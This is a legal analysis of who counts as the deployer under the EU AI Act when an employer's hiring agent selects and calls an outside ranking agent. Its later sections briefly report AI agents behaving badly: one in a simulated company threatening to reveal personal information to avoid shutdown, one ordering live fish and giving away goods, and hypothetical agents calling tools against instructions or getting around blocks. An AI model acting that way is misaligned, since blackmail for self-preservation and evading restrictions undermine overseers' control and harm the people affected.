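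In one of the EDPB's examples, a large cloud provider offers a standardised storage service on terms that customers must take or leave. A company that stores its customers' data there is still the controller, because it decided to use the service for its own purposes. An employer that accepts a vendor's non-negotiable terms for a ranking agent is in a similar position, because it could still decide whether to use the agent.

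The best linguistic argument for the contractual reading is probably that the AI Act uses "authority" where the GDPR uses "determines". To determine something is to do it in fact, whereas authority can be a legal position. A company director, for example, has authority over the staff even when nobody follows her instructions. The EDPB's guidelines do not answer this argument because they interpret the GDPR's definition.

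But a legal position of this kind includes a power to decide. If the employer's contract entitles it to set the ranking criteria and obliges the vendor to apply them, the employer has power over how the vendor's system ranks its applicants, and that power is why the contract supports its authority. A clause that merely calls the vendor "the deployer" gives the vendor no such power. The EDPB's concern about circumvention applies equally to the AI Act, since companies could assign the deployer's role to a subsidiary with no staff if such a clause were enough.

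### Legal role, agreed task and financial loss

The contractual reading is appealing partly because it merges three questions. A regulator needs to know who the deployer is. The companies need to know which of them has agreed to do a task, such as telling applicants about the AI system, and which of them bears the loss if something goes wrong.

Suppose a contract between the employer and the vendor names the vendor as "the deployer" of the ranking agent. It requires the vendor to tell every applicant that an AI system is ranking them, and to compensate the employer for losses of up to EUR 200,000 if it fails to do so. The employer still decides which applications to rank and what to do with the scores.

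| Question | What settles it | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the deployer? | Article 3(4), applied to the facts | The employer, on the control reading |
| Who has agreed to inform the applicants? | The contract | The vendor |
| Who bears the loss if nobody informs them? | The contract and the national law that applies to it | The vendor, up to the agreed limit |

If the vendor forgets to inform the 400 applicants, a regulator can hold the employer responsible, because Article 26(11) gives this duty to the deployer. The second clause gives the employer a claim against the vendor, which the third clause limits to EUR 200,000, but it is no defence against the regulator. Article 26 does not deal with claims between the companies, and national law may restrict the employer's right to recover a fine from the vendor.

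Sending the notices would not have made the vendor the deployer either. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission writes that labelling AI-generated content does not by itself make somebody a deployer. For example, other laws may require a broadcaster to label a deep fake that a private person made. By the same logic, a vendor that informs applicants on an employer's behalf is carrying out a task, and the employer keeps the legal duty.

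Data protection law separates these questions too. Joint controllers must agree who will perform which duties, but according to the EDPB, people can exercise their rights against each controller regardless of the agreement's terms. Supervisory authorities do not have to accept the parties' view of who is a joint controller.

The most useful contract terms describe who makes the decisions. Jones Walker recommends that companies record in their agency and vendor agreements who decides whether to use AI, who checks whether the output is a deep fake and who applies the label. Only the first of these bears directly on who the deployer is, as the other two assign tasks. For the ranking agent, a regulator would learn more from a clause under which the employer sets the cut-off score than from one that calls the employer a deployer.

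### Three ways to obtain access

#### The employer holds the account

In the simplest arrangement, an employee opens an account with the ranking agent's vendor, accepts its terms on the employer's behalf and stores the access key in the hiring agent. The contract shows that the employer knew of the ranking agent and obtained access to it. If the employee selected a recruitment package, the contract also shows what the employer wanted the ranking agent for. The contract and the call records together are strong evidence that the employer is the deployer.

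The account alone does not show that the employer used the ranking agent, since companies sometimes pay for software they never open. It also does not show who made a particular call. If a contractor that runs the hiring agent secretly uses the employer's key to rank candidates for another client, the employer has not decided on that use. The vendor's records would look the same as if the candidates were for the employer's own vacancies, so a regulator would also need the contractor's instructions and the details of the vacancies.

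#### A platform holds the account

The employer may instead subscribe to a recruitment platform that supplies the hiring agent and has its own account with the vendor. All 400 calls then use the platform's key, and the vendor may never learn the employer's name. The employer has a contract with the platform but not with the vendor.

The vendor's contract proves that the platform obtained access and pays for it. If holding the account were decisive, the platform, not the employer, would be the deployer, even if the employer had switched on the ranking function and written the criteria itself. That result is hard to accept, because the employer would be making the same decisions as in the first arrangement, and the two arrangements would differ only in whose key the software sends.

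The contract between the employer and the platform is more informative. It may name the ranking agent, let the employer turn it off, or let the employer control the cut-off score. Any of these terms would be evidence of the employer's authority, and the last would be the strongest. If the platform reserves the right to choose and replace ranking tools without telling its customers, the employer looks more like someone buying a shortlist. Neither contract can establish whether the employer used the options it had, or whether the platform is also a deployer.

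An employer that is the deployer but has no contract with the vendor has no contractual right to ask the vendor for help or records, so it must get what it needs through the platform. It should arrange this in its contract with the platform, but its duties apply even if it has not.

#### The agent accepts the terms

In the third arrangement, the hiring agent finds the ranking agent online, accepts the vendor's standard terms and sends the first application seconds later. The European Commission expects agents to do such things, and its July 2026 guidelines mention agents that negotiate or conclude contracts. Jones Walker point out that whether a negotiating counterparty is software matters less than "who is bound by what it agrees to".

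The hiring agent might not disclose that it acts for the employer. The Commission expects this disclosure when an agent interacts with natural persons, but the vendor's sign-up might not involve a person if it is fully automatic. The vendor might then know its customer only from a payment method or an email address.

The stored terms can prove which version the agent accepted, when, and for what stated purpose. If the agent paid from a budget the company had given it, the payment also shows that somebody there had allowed it to buy services. The terms cannot show that anyone at the company had heard of this vendor.

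The applicable contract law determines whether the terms bind the employer, but not who the deployer is. A court might hold that the employer must pay for the 400 scores because it let its agent make purchases. That ruling would not decide whether the employer had authority over the ranking agent's use under Article 3(4). If the court instead found no valid contract, the ranking agent would still have scored the applicants, and the employer's agent would still have used those scores to reject 388 of them.

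The employer can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the hiring agent ask for approval before it accepts any terms. If a recruiter reads what the ranking agent does and approves it, the arrangement is much like the first one, because a person has chosen the system for the company. Without that approval, the acceptance record shows only what the software did, and the employer's authority depends on the general instructions and permissions it had already given the hiring agent.

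## When no person chose or watched the call

An employer that lets its hiring agent find its own tools may never decide on any particular system. The European Commission ties authority to responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used, but the agent can make both choices while it runs. It selects a system, decides what to send and acts on the answer, and the employer may find out only if someone reads the logs.

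The lack of supervision does not help the employer. If it did, a company could escape its duty of human oversight by neglecting that duty. It is much harder to say whether a company can be responsible for a decision to deploy a system it has never heard of.

Whether the employer used the called system under its authority depends on how the agent came to call it. The answers below assume that the employer itself configured the hiring agent and that no other company influenced which tools the agent may use. They are inferences from the Act and the guidelines.

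| How the ranking agent came to receive the call | Is the employer its deployer? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An employee connected it to the hiring agent | Yes | High |
| The hiring agent picked it from a list that staff had approved | Yes, once the hiring agent calls it | Fairly high |
| The hiring agent found it in a public registry | Probably, if the employer could expect its agent to use a tool of this kind | Moderate |
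| The hiring agent called another company's system, which then called the ranking agent | Probably not | Moderate |
| The hiring agent called it against instructions | Probably, if the employer left access open and used the scores; probably not, if it blocked access and discarded them | Low |

### Systems that staff selected

If an employee connected the ranking agent to the hiring agent, the employer is almost certainly the deployer. A person chose to use this particular system and decided what it was for, while the hiring agent decides only when to call it and which applications to send. Companies are just as responsible for software they schedule to run at night, when nobody is in the office, as for software their staff run by hand.

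An agent has more discretion when it chooses from an approved list. Suppose the recruitment department tests and approves five ranking tools, and the hiring agent uses whichever is cheapest that day. The employer is the deployer of that tool, even though no person chose among the five, because the department had approved that particular system. Similarly, a company that tossed a coin between two tools would be the deployer of the one it then used, because it had decided to accept either. The employer is not the deployer of the tools its agent never calls, since Article 3(4) requires use.

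The answer is slightly less certain than for a fixed connection because not every list reflects a decision by the employer. The hiring agent may come with a catalogue of 3,000 tools that the employer switched on without reading, which is hardly different from sending the agent to a public registry. Staff may also have approved a tool for one purpose only. If they approved a general assistant for translating CVs and the hiring agent uses it to rank candidates, they decided to deploy the assistant, but not for ranking.

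### The argument for attribution

Even when staff did not choose which AI system to call, they decided to let the agent choose. The employer gave the hiring agent a goal, access to outside tools and perhaps a budget, knowing the agent would use them for recruitment. A manager who asks the front desk to book any available caterer has ordered the lunch, even if she never learns the caterer's name. By the same reasoning, the employer decided to deploy whatever system its agent picked.

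An agent cannot be a deployer, so its choice to call another AI system must count as the company's or as nobody's, unless the vendor somehow made that choice by offering the service.

Treating the agent's choice as nobody's would have odd results. An employer could lose a deployer's duties by replacing its recruiter with software. An employer that approved five tools would be the deployer of each one its agent called, but it could avoid those duties by taking less care and letting the agent use anything on the internet.

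Even with automated calls, the employer would still be the deployer of the hiring agent, which is probably high-risk itself because it reduces 400 applications to 12. The vendor would still have a provider's duties for the ranking agent. Applicants would lose more if the software making the calls were not high-risk, because there might then be no deployer of a high-risk system at all. Even that would be conceivable under the Act, which accepts that some AI systems have no deployer. For example, someone who uses a chatbot privately is not a deployer.

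So the odd results are a good reason to prefer attribution where the wording allows it, but they cannot replace the decision the Commission's definition requires.

### Employees, contractors and software

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company can already be responsible for choices that its management never made. The Commission does not treat employees who act under a company's instructions and control as separate deployers. The company also remains the deployer if contractors or freelancers operate the system on its behalf and under its responsibility and control. The Commission had much the same rule in February 2025, but referred to employees acting "within the procedures" of the company instead of under its instructions.

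Suppose a recruiter finds the ranking agent in a public registry and uses it to fill a vacancy, as her job allows. The employer is the deployer, although no manager has heard of the tool. The hiring agent does the same work for the same purpose, also on the employer's instructions. It seems arbitrary to treat the employer as the deployer in one case and not in the other.

But the main weakness of the comparison is that the rule on employees explains how a person's decision becomes the company's. When the recruiter selects the tool, she knows its name, can read its instructions for use and can ask a lawyer whether she may use it. When the hiring agent selects the tool, there may be nobody at the company who considered it, and so no human decision to attribute to the company.

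The Commission wrote that a company "remains" a deployer when it involves contractors, so the company must already have been one. The rule on employees likewise concerns a system in use under the company's authority. Neither rule implies that a company has authority over everything its workers use, let alone everything its software does.

Control over software differs from control over people. An employer can restrict which internet addresses its agent contacts and record every call, which it could hardly do with a recruiter. But a recruiter understands unwritten limits. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the agent lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

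An employee would have known not to order fish, even without a rule against it. Still, the purchase belonged to someone other than the software. An agent's unpredictability makes it harder to argue that a company directed a particular act, but it does not point to anyone else who could be responsible.

The hiring agent resembles an employee more than an independent contractor. It works only for the employer, within whatever limits the employer sets. Unlike a recruitment firm that selects its own ranking software, it has no business or clients of its own, and no reasons of its own for choosing one program over another.

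### Agents that act for somebody

The European Commission comes closest to describing an agent's legal position in paragraph 31 of its transparency guidelines. It expects providers to design agents that disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. One reason it gives is the need for transparency about "the delegation of authority and accountability for the consequences of their actions". The paragraph also covers agents that work with other agents.

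Delegated authority has to come from somewhere, so the paragraph suggests that the hiring agent acts with the employer's authority even when nobody approves the individual step. It would be strange if the agent could tell an applicant that it was acting for the employer while the employer claimed to have nothing to do with the agent's choice of tools.

The paragraph is limited evidence, however, because it interprets Article 50(1), which places a duty on an agent's provider to benefit people who deal with the agent. "Authority" here probably means the power to act for somebody else, as when a lawyer signs a contract for a client. The hiring agent may have that power even if the employer lacks authority over the use of some of the systems the agent calls.

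The Commission also wants agents to make themselves known to the people instructing them at key steps, such as authorisation, reporting and relying on the output of other AI systems. It does not require the agent to name those systems, but a careful provider could have it do so. If the shortlist named the ranking agent and the recruiter carried on using it, a person would then have decided to use that agent.

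### Automated acts in contract law

Contract law has dealt with automated acts for decades. In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template that states can enact, and later published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding who an automated action is attributed to. If they have not, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", who cannot disown it solely because the outcome was unexpected.

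According to the guide, this means the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deploys the system, who controls how it operates and who benefits from the action. The person does not need to know about the individual operations. UNCITRAL avoided saying that an automated system makes a "decision", because the word could imply that the system has a will of its own. In UNCITRAL's view, the system generates the outcome of a decision-making process that someone else has deployed.

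If the hiring agent signs up for the ranking agent and sends it 400 applications, the employer probably has the strongest link to both acts, because it runs the hiring agent, sets the agent's limits and wants the shortlist. The model law is therefore a good answer to an employer that claims its software, and not the employer itself, called the ranking agent.

The model law can establish whose call it was, but whether the call amounted to using the ranking agent under the employer's authority depends on the AI Act. Making a request does not always mean using an AI system. If the hiring agent ordered a shortlist from a recruitment firm, the order would also be the employer's act, but the employer would not be the deployer of the firm's software.

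UNCITRAL also limited the model law to forming and performing contracts, and left other laws on the use of automated systems unaffected. The model law distinguishes attribution from liability, which depends on other rules. Article 10 prevents a party from escaping the consequences of breaking the law solely because it used an automated system, and the guide mentions AI governance laws in this connection. But Article 10 would matter for a deployer's duties only if the employer already had them.

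The model law has no force until a state enacts it. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, legislation on the subject will probably take time. The institute and UNCITRAL are therefore drafting terms that companies can put into their contracts sooner.

### The argument against attribution

A general decision to automate recruitment is not obviously "the decision to deploy the system" that the Commission's definition requires.

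The difficulty is clearer with less important tools. An employer that lets its agent search the internet has allowed it to contact any AI system that answers. The agent may use a search engine that summarises its results, a translation service, and a chatbot on a university's website that confirms when a degree course ended. If permission to choose were enough, the single setting that allows internet searches would make the employer the deployer of all three.

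Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make some of the Act's assumptions harder to maintain, including that an AI system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it and that the law can divide responsibility between human actors with distinct roles. An opponent of attribution could conclude that the definition was written for human choices and that only the legislature can extend it. But a court could respond to the same problem by reading the existing words broadly, so that the Act continues to protect people.

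The possibility of a fine adds to the objection. A basic principle of Union law is that people must be able to tell in advance which conduct the law penalises. An employer whose agent searches a public registry cannot know in advance which systems it will be using.

The European Commission shows some sympathy for this concern when it discusses companies outside the Union. It writes that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" in the Union should not by itself subject a foreign provider to certain transparency duties. Foreign deployers also escape those duties if their content reaches people in the Union through channels they could not foresee or control. These statements concern the Act's territorial reach, not the meaning of authority, but they show that the Commission does not want duties to depend on events a company could not anticipate.

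Still, the principle requires only that the rule be foreseeable. An employer can foresee that an agent with access to recruitment tools will use one, even if it cannot predict which. It probably cannot foresee its agent's conversation with the university's chatbot. The objection is therefore convincing against attributing every call to the employer, but not against attributing its agent's use of tools that the employer equipped it to find.

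### Fines without management's knowledge

In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), case C-807/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a company's responsibility for breaches of the GDPR. Deutsche Wohnen is a property company with some 163,000 homes. Its group stored tenants' personal data in an electronic filing system, and Berlin's data protection authority could not establish whether the storage was necessary or whether the companies would erase data they no longer needed. In 2019 the authority fined Deutsche Wohnen more than EUR 14 million, mainly for failing to take the measures needed to erase such data regularly.

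A regional court in Berlin closed the case. In its view, only a natural person could commit such an offence under German law, and only the acts of a company's representatives or governing bodies could be attributed to the company. A higher court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR allowed these restrictions.

The CJEU held that it did not. A company is liable for infringements by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, not only by its managers. The authority does not have to attribute the infringement to an identified person first, because that requirement could weaken the deterrent effect of fines. The company's management need not have acted or even known. The authority must, however, show that the company infringed the rules intentionally or negligently. It can show this if the company "could not be unaware" that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not the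 company realised it was.

By analogy, the employer could not defend itself by showing that its directors had never heard of the ranking agent, or that no individual employee had broken the law. Both are likely to be true whenever an agent selects its own tools. The CJEU took its rule on management's knowledge from competition law, so it may also apply the rule to fines under the AI Act.

The judgment is less helpful on whether the employer is a deployer. The Court of Justice of the European Union was deciding when an authority can fine a controller, not what makes a company a controller. It referred to persons acting on a company's behalf, and it is uncertain whether it would treat software the same way. The case also differed greatly from an unnoticed automated call, because the authority had told Deutsche Wohnen about the problem 11 months before the period covered by the main fine.

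The requirement of fault partly answers the objection about foreseeability. If a similar requirement applies under the AI Act, an employer could be the deployer of a system and still avoid a fine because it could not have known that its conduct was unlawful. A court could then interpret "under its authority" fairly broadly without punishing companies that had done nothing wrong. But the CJEU derived this requirement from the wording and purpose of the GDPR, and the AI Act has its own article on penalties.

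### A tool from a public registry

A sensible middle position is that the employer's general decision covers the systems it could reasonably expect its agent to use for the purpose it set. Article 3(4) contains no such test, but an optional article in the UNCITRAL model law has a similar one. It can prevent one party from relying on an automated action that the other party "could not reasonably have expected". The guide treats this as an objective question that depends on circumstances such as the type of transaction and the information available about the system.

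If the employer told its agent to find the best CV-ranking tool available, it is almost certainly the deployer of the tool the agent finds. A person decided that an outside AI system should rank the applicants and left the agent to choose only which one. The position is similar if the employer asked only for a shortlist but gave its agent access to a registry of recruitment tools and a budget to pay for them, because it presumably expected the agent to use one.

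An employer's staff might give its agent internet access only to check the addresses of applicants' former employers, and the agent might then find and use a ranking agent that accepts applications from anyone. It is doubtful whether the employer is then using the ranking agent under its authority. The employer could have anticipated this use if its agent's documentation warned that the agent looks for new tools by itself. Without such a warning, the decision to allow internet access has little to do with ranking applicants.

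Time also matters. Perhaps nobody has had a chance to notice a single call, but over three months of calls and monthly invoices the employer has had several chances, and its continued use of the hiring agent looks more like acceptance of the tool. If a recruiter sees the ranking agent's name in a log and leaves the connection in place, the employer is in nearly the same position as if she had set it up herself.

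A court could still require a deployer to have made a decision about the particular system. But an employer can meet the Commission's wording on purposes and use without knowing the system's name. For that reason, and because the Act aims to protect people, the employer is more likely than not the deployer.

### A system called by another called system

An employee may have connected the hiring agent to a vendor's screening agent, which then calls the ranking agent without telling anyone. If the screening agent instead belonged to the employer and ran on its instructions, the extra step would make no difference, because the employer would have divided the work between two of its own agents. Its status as a deployer would then depend on how the screening agent came to select the ranking agent.

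If the vendor runs the screening agent, the employer is probably not the deployer of the ranking agent. The employer decided to use the screening agent, but it did not decide which tools that agent may call and cannot remove one of them. It may well expect a screening service to rely on several AI systems, since customers often know that their suppliers use other suppliers. But reasonable expectation is not enough here, because the employer set limits only for its own agent.

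The UNCITRAL factors lead to the same result. The vendor controls how the screening agent operates, so it has a stronger link to the second call than the employer does, even though the employer benefits from the scores.

The answer would change if the employer had told the screening agent to use this ranking agent, or could switch the ranking agent on and off in its account settings. The employer would then have made a decision about the ranking agent, even though another company's software carried out that decision.

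Under paragraph 31 of the transparency guidelines, if the ranking agent also interviewed applicants by text message, it would have to disclose for whom it was acting. The European Commission does not explain whether that would be the employer or the vendor whose screening agent had called it. This is one reason for only moderate confidence that the employer is not the deployer.

### Calls against instructions

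An employer may forbid its hiring agent to use outside AI systems and later find that it called the ranking agent anyway. Experimental evidence supports this concern. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which an agent in a simulated company learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Nobody had told it to do this, and no reasonable user would have wanted it to.

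According to a Press Trust of India report in September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training queried an outside chatbot. The Act, however, excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. The European Commission points out that this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as a town's trial of facial recognition on volunteers during carnival. It would therefore not exempt an employer that tried out a hiring agent on real applicants. Special rules apply to some real-world tests.

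The employer has a better argument here than when its agent finds a tool in a registry. Besides not choosing the ranking agent, it decided that its agent should not use such systems at all, which is the opposite of deciding to deploy one.

The Commission's rule on employees covers people who act under a company's instructions and control, so it does not settle whether the company is the deployer when its agent calls a tool and no person chose or watched the call. A recruiter who secretly used a forbidden ranking tool might arguably be using it under her own authority. An agent cannot use a tool under its own authority, so if the employer is not the deployer, perhaps nobody is.

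In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held companies liable for anyone acting on their behalf in the course of business, without requiring that the person had followed instructions. The Court did not discuss a worker who had disobeyed an explicit ban, but a company probably could not avoid all fines by forbidding its staff to break the law. By the same reasoning, a ban in the hiring agent's instructions should not protect the employer on its own.

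The employer's enforcement of the ban therefore matters more than the ban itself. Suppose the employer told the agent not to use outside AI systems but left the agent's internet access open, gave it a means of payment and never checked the logs. If the agent then used the ranking agent's scores to reject 388 people, the employer is probably the deployer, because it could easily have prevented the calls and its recruitment depended on the results.

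The opposite answer is more likely if the employer blocked access to outside AI systems, the agent got around the block, and the employer discarded the scores as soon as it found out. In that case, the employer had decided against using the system and taken reasonable steps to enforce that decision. If it had also relied on the scores for weeks without knowing where they came from, the arguments are too evenly balanced for a confident answer.

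Once the employer knows about the calls, its own conduct matters more than the agent's. If it lets them continue, it has decided to use the ranking agent and is clearly the deployer from then on. If it stops the calls but still invites the 12 shortlisted people to interviews, its position is less clear. A company that merely receives an AI system's output is not a deployer, but this employer's own agent requested the scores, and the employer is now knowingly using them to decide whom to hire.

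## What a deployer must do for a system its agent calls

If the employer is the ranking agent's deployer, it has the duties in Article 26 even though software makes every call. These duties apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further delay, because the legislature set fixed dates that do not depend on when the technical standards are ready.

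Most of the duties require some preparation before the first of the 400 calls. An employer whose staff chose the ranking agent has time to prepare. But if the hiring agent finds the ranking agent in a registry during a run, it may receive all 400 scores before anyone at the company knows the ranking agent exists.

### The Article 26 duties applied to the ranking agent

Article 26(1), in the consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces, requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they follow the instructions for use. Suppose the ranking agent's instructions limit it to applications in English or German. Before the first call, somebody at the employer has to read this and set the hiring agent not to send it applications in French. A hiring agent that finds the ranking agent at run time could download the instructions and might apply them correctly.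 But the employer would have taken no measures to ensure this, unless it had already programmed its agent to refuse any tool whose instructions it could not obtain and follow.

Before the first call, the employer should name a recruiter to carry out the human oversight required by Article 26(2), teach her what the scores mean and when they are unreliable, and give her a way to stop the calls. The duty does not require anyone to approve each call, and Article 26(3) leaves the employer free to organise its own staff when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider indicates.

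If the hiring agent finds a ranking tool on its own, nobody has been assigned to oversee the tool when the first score arrives. The employer could appoint someone in advance to oversee any ranking tool the agent might find, but that person would know only the common weaknesses of such tools, not the oversight measures this vendor recommends. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's oversight rules for providers ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. Deployers face much the same difficulty with their own oversight duties.

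The duty to check input data applies only as far as the deployer controls the data. In the hiring case, the employer has much control because its agent selects and sends the applications. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. Before the first call, the employer can test whether its agent sends complete CVs or drops pages from scanned ones. It can also check that the vendor designed the tool for this kind of vacancy, since a tool for ranking engineers may give nurses meaningless scores. If the employer left these checks until run time, the agent could compare the vacancy with the vendor's description, but nobody would have tested a sample first.

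Article 26(5) requires the employer to monitor the ranking agent on the basis of its instructions for use and to report risks and serious incidents. Part of the preparation is finding out how to contact the vendor and the supervisory authority. Noticing a problem is harder, because a single score rarely looks suspicious. If the ranking agent marks down people who took parental leave, the pattern appears only across many applications, so the employer has to store the scores with the applications and compare them.

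An agent that selects a different tool for each vacancy makes such a comparison nearly impossible, because the employer never collects enough scores from any one tool. By the time a recruiter suspects a problem with a tool, the agent may have stopped using it, in which case suspending its use would achieve nothing.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Before the first call, the employer can choose an account that lets it export the ranking agent's logs from the vendor. If the hiring agent signs up for a basic account without access to those logs, the employer does not breach the article by failing to keep them, because it does not control them. It would still have to keep the logs of the hiring agent, which is probably high-risk too. The hiring agent's logs may show what it sent and received, but not how the ranking agent arrived at a score.

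Article 26(7) requires employers to inform "workers' representatives and the affected workers" before they use a high-risk system at the workplace. It is doubtful whether outside applicants count as workers, but some of the 400 may be current employees seeking promotion. A hiring agent that found a ranking tool could message these employees and wait before calling the tool for the first time. But an automatic message may not be enough, because the employer must also follow any national procedures for informing workers and their representatives.

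Article 26(11) requires the employer to tell all 400 applicants that they are subject to the ranking agent, because it assists in a decision about them. The article does not specify when the employer must do so or expressly require it to name the product. A statement on the application form that an AI system will score and rank applications may therefore be enough, even if the hiring agent has not yet selected the system. Of the deployer's duties, this is the easiest to perform for a tool the agent finds at run time. An employer that never expected its agent to use such a tool, and so left the statement out, will still fail to perform it.

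A city council that recruits in this way has further duties. Under Article 26(8), a public authority must not use a high-risk system if it finds the system is missing from the EU database. Under Article 27, the council must also send the results of its fundamental rights assessment to the market surveillance authority. It may rely on an earlier assessment "in similar cases", which could help if its agent switches between similar tools that staff have already examined.

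A deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, the Act's limit for most operator duties.

### Duties that nobody can perform

An employer could use these difficulties to argue that the legislature cannot have meant it to be the deployer of a system its agent finds at run time. Legislatures do not normally impose duties that nobody can perform, and no company can train a recruiter to oversee a system it has never heard of, or tell its workers about that system in advance.

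The legislature evidently had in mind a deployer that plans ahead, and a company cannot plan to use a system it does not know exists. An employer must inform workers before it uses a system. Article 26(8) refers to a system that public authorities "envisage using", and Article 27 requires public bodies to describe how long and how often they intend to use each system.

The other side can answer that the employer itself made the duties impossible, because its staff gave the hiring agent access to an open registry when they could have limited it to systems they had examined. Suppose a haulage firm lets its drivers collect sealed barrels without asking what is in them. The firm could hardly claim exemption from the rules on dangerous goods on the grounds that it does not know which labels to use. It would have to stop collecting barrels with unknown contents.

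Article 26(8) also supports this side. The legislature foresaw that a public authority might want to use a system that did not meet a legal condition, and it prohibited the use rather than excusing the authority from being a deployer. The duty to suspend a system that may present a risk follows the same logic, since a deployer that cannot use a system properly has to stop using it.

A company can perform a deployer's duties if it limits its agent's choice of tools, which defeats the argument that the duties are impossible to perform. The duties are therefore not evidence that the legislature meant to exclude a company that sets no limits. But this does not prove that such a company is a deployer, because it has to restrict its agent only if it already has a deployer's duties, which is the point in dispute.

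The argument from impossibility is stronger where the employer could not have restricted the choice of system. If a vendor's screening agent calls the ranking agent without telling anyone, the employer cannot prepare by changing its own software's settings and could only give up the screening service. The same is true if the hiring agent gets around a well-designed block. In both cases, the difficulty of performing the duties is a reason to think the employer is probably not the deployer.

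Requiring companies to restrict their agents makes the agents less useful, because part of their value is the freedom to find new tools. In recruitment, the requirement comes close to banning companies from letting an agent search an open registry for tools that rank people. The loss would be very large if the same duties applied to everything an agent called, but many of the systems it calls are not high-risk.

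DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) lists recruitment tools that may fall outside the high-risk rules if they do not affect the substance of a decision. They include tools that structure CV data, detect duplicates or plan interviews. The deployer of a tool outside the high-risk rules has no Article 26 duties, but it must still support its staff's AI literacy and, for some systems, meet duties under Article 50. An employer that is the deployer of a translation service its agent found online would therefore have few duties for that service.

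A small difference in function can make a tool high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines exempt a system that only writes a job description using tasks and qualifications set by a human recruiter, but the system would be high-risk if it worked out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the job. An agent searching for a tool to write a job advertisement might find both kinds in the same registry, so the employer can't safely leave the classification to its agent.

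Where the employer configures its own agent, the better argument is therefore that it should be required to restrict the agent. The duties are demanding, but they apply to a limited group of systems, and the employer decides whether its agent can reach those systems.

### Restricting what the agent can reach

Before a company can restrict its agent, it has to know what the agent can do and which systems it can contact. The exhaustive inventory that Nannini, Smith and colleagues propose in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (April 2026) would provide this information. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the kind of external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

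The paper applies this approach to common categories of agent. A recruitment agent, for example, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. It connects to applicant-tracking software, a calendar, email and an internal personnel database. Because it screens and ranks applicants, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, along with the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

A deployer could extend the inventory to record, for each AI system, whether it is high-risk, where its instructions are, who oversees it, how to disconnect it and when it came onto the market. The date matters because the transitional rule exempts some older high-risk systems. An agent that alternates between two similar tools might use one to which the Article 26 duties apply and one to which they do not, and without the date the deployer would not know which was which.

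An employer can complete its inventory before launch only if the agent's choice of tools is limited. If the agent can search an open registry, the employer can list the registry but not the tools the agent will find there. It could record each tool when the agent first uses it, but that would be too late to prepare for that use.

The paper also recommends keeping the limits on an agent's permissions outside its generative model. For the hiring agent, this could mean ordinary program code that blocks every address not on the approved list. A written instruction to use only approved tools is weaker, because the model has to interpret it and may not follow it. A public employer could have the same code check the EU database before each new connection, and a private employer could do so voluntarily.

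### When a call could make the company a provider

An approved system can still create legal problems if the agent uses it for a new purpose. Suppose the ranking agent is unavailable, and the hiring agent instead asks a general-purpose assistant to rank the 400 applications. The employer might then become a provider under Article 25(1)(c), which covers changes to a system's intended purpose. The rule applies only to a system "which has not been classified as high-risk" and that the change makes high-risk.

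As a provider, the employer would have the duties in Article 16. For example, it would need a quality management system, and the assistant would have to pass a conformity assessment before the employer put it into service for ranking. This assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. No company can complete these steps in the time between one call by its agent and the next.

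Whether Article 25(1)(c) applies depends partly on how the original provider presents the assistant. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft high-risk guidelines, a broadly marketed assistant is already high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes those uses. The limits must be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

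| How the provider presents the assistant | Status under the draft | Employer's likely role if its agent ranks applicants with it |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for all kinds of work, with no consistent exclusion of recruitment | Already high-risk | Deployer |
| The terms exclude recruitment, but the sales material promotes it | Already high-risk | Deployer, in breach of the terms |
| All materials clearly exclude recruitment and other high-risk uses | Not high-risk | Possibly provider |

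DLA Piper reads paragraph 12 as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. But the firm also writes that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose and may therefore take on a provider's duties. That second view is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which bases the intended purpose on the provider's documents. If the draft is right, an employer that uses a broadly marketed assistant to rank job applicants does not change the assistant's purpose, because ranking applicants was already part of that purpose.

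The employer would then be the deployer of a high-risk system whose provider may never have accepted that it was high-risk. The assistant might come with no instructions for ranking applicants, which would make it hard for the employer to meet its duties under Article 26(1). It would be sensible for the employer to block that use.

Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider of a system to help a new provider with technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. An employer whose agent ignores such an exclusion could therefore have to show that a system it did not build meets the Act's requirements, without any right under Article 25(2) to help from the company that built it.

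All this is easier to accept if staff set up the assistant as a substitute for the ranking agent, because the employer then chose the new purpose. If the hiring agent started using the assistant for ranking without such a setup, it is unclear whether anyone modified the intended purpose. Article 25(1) applies to companies and people, so the hiring agent itself cannot become a provider.

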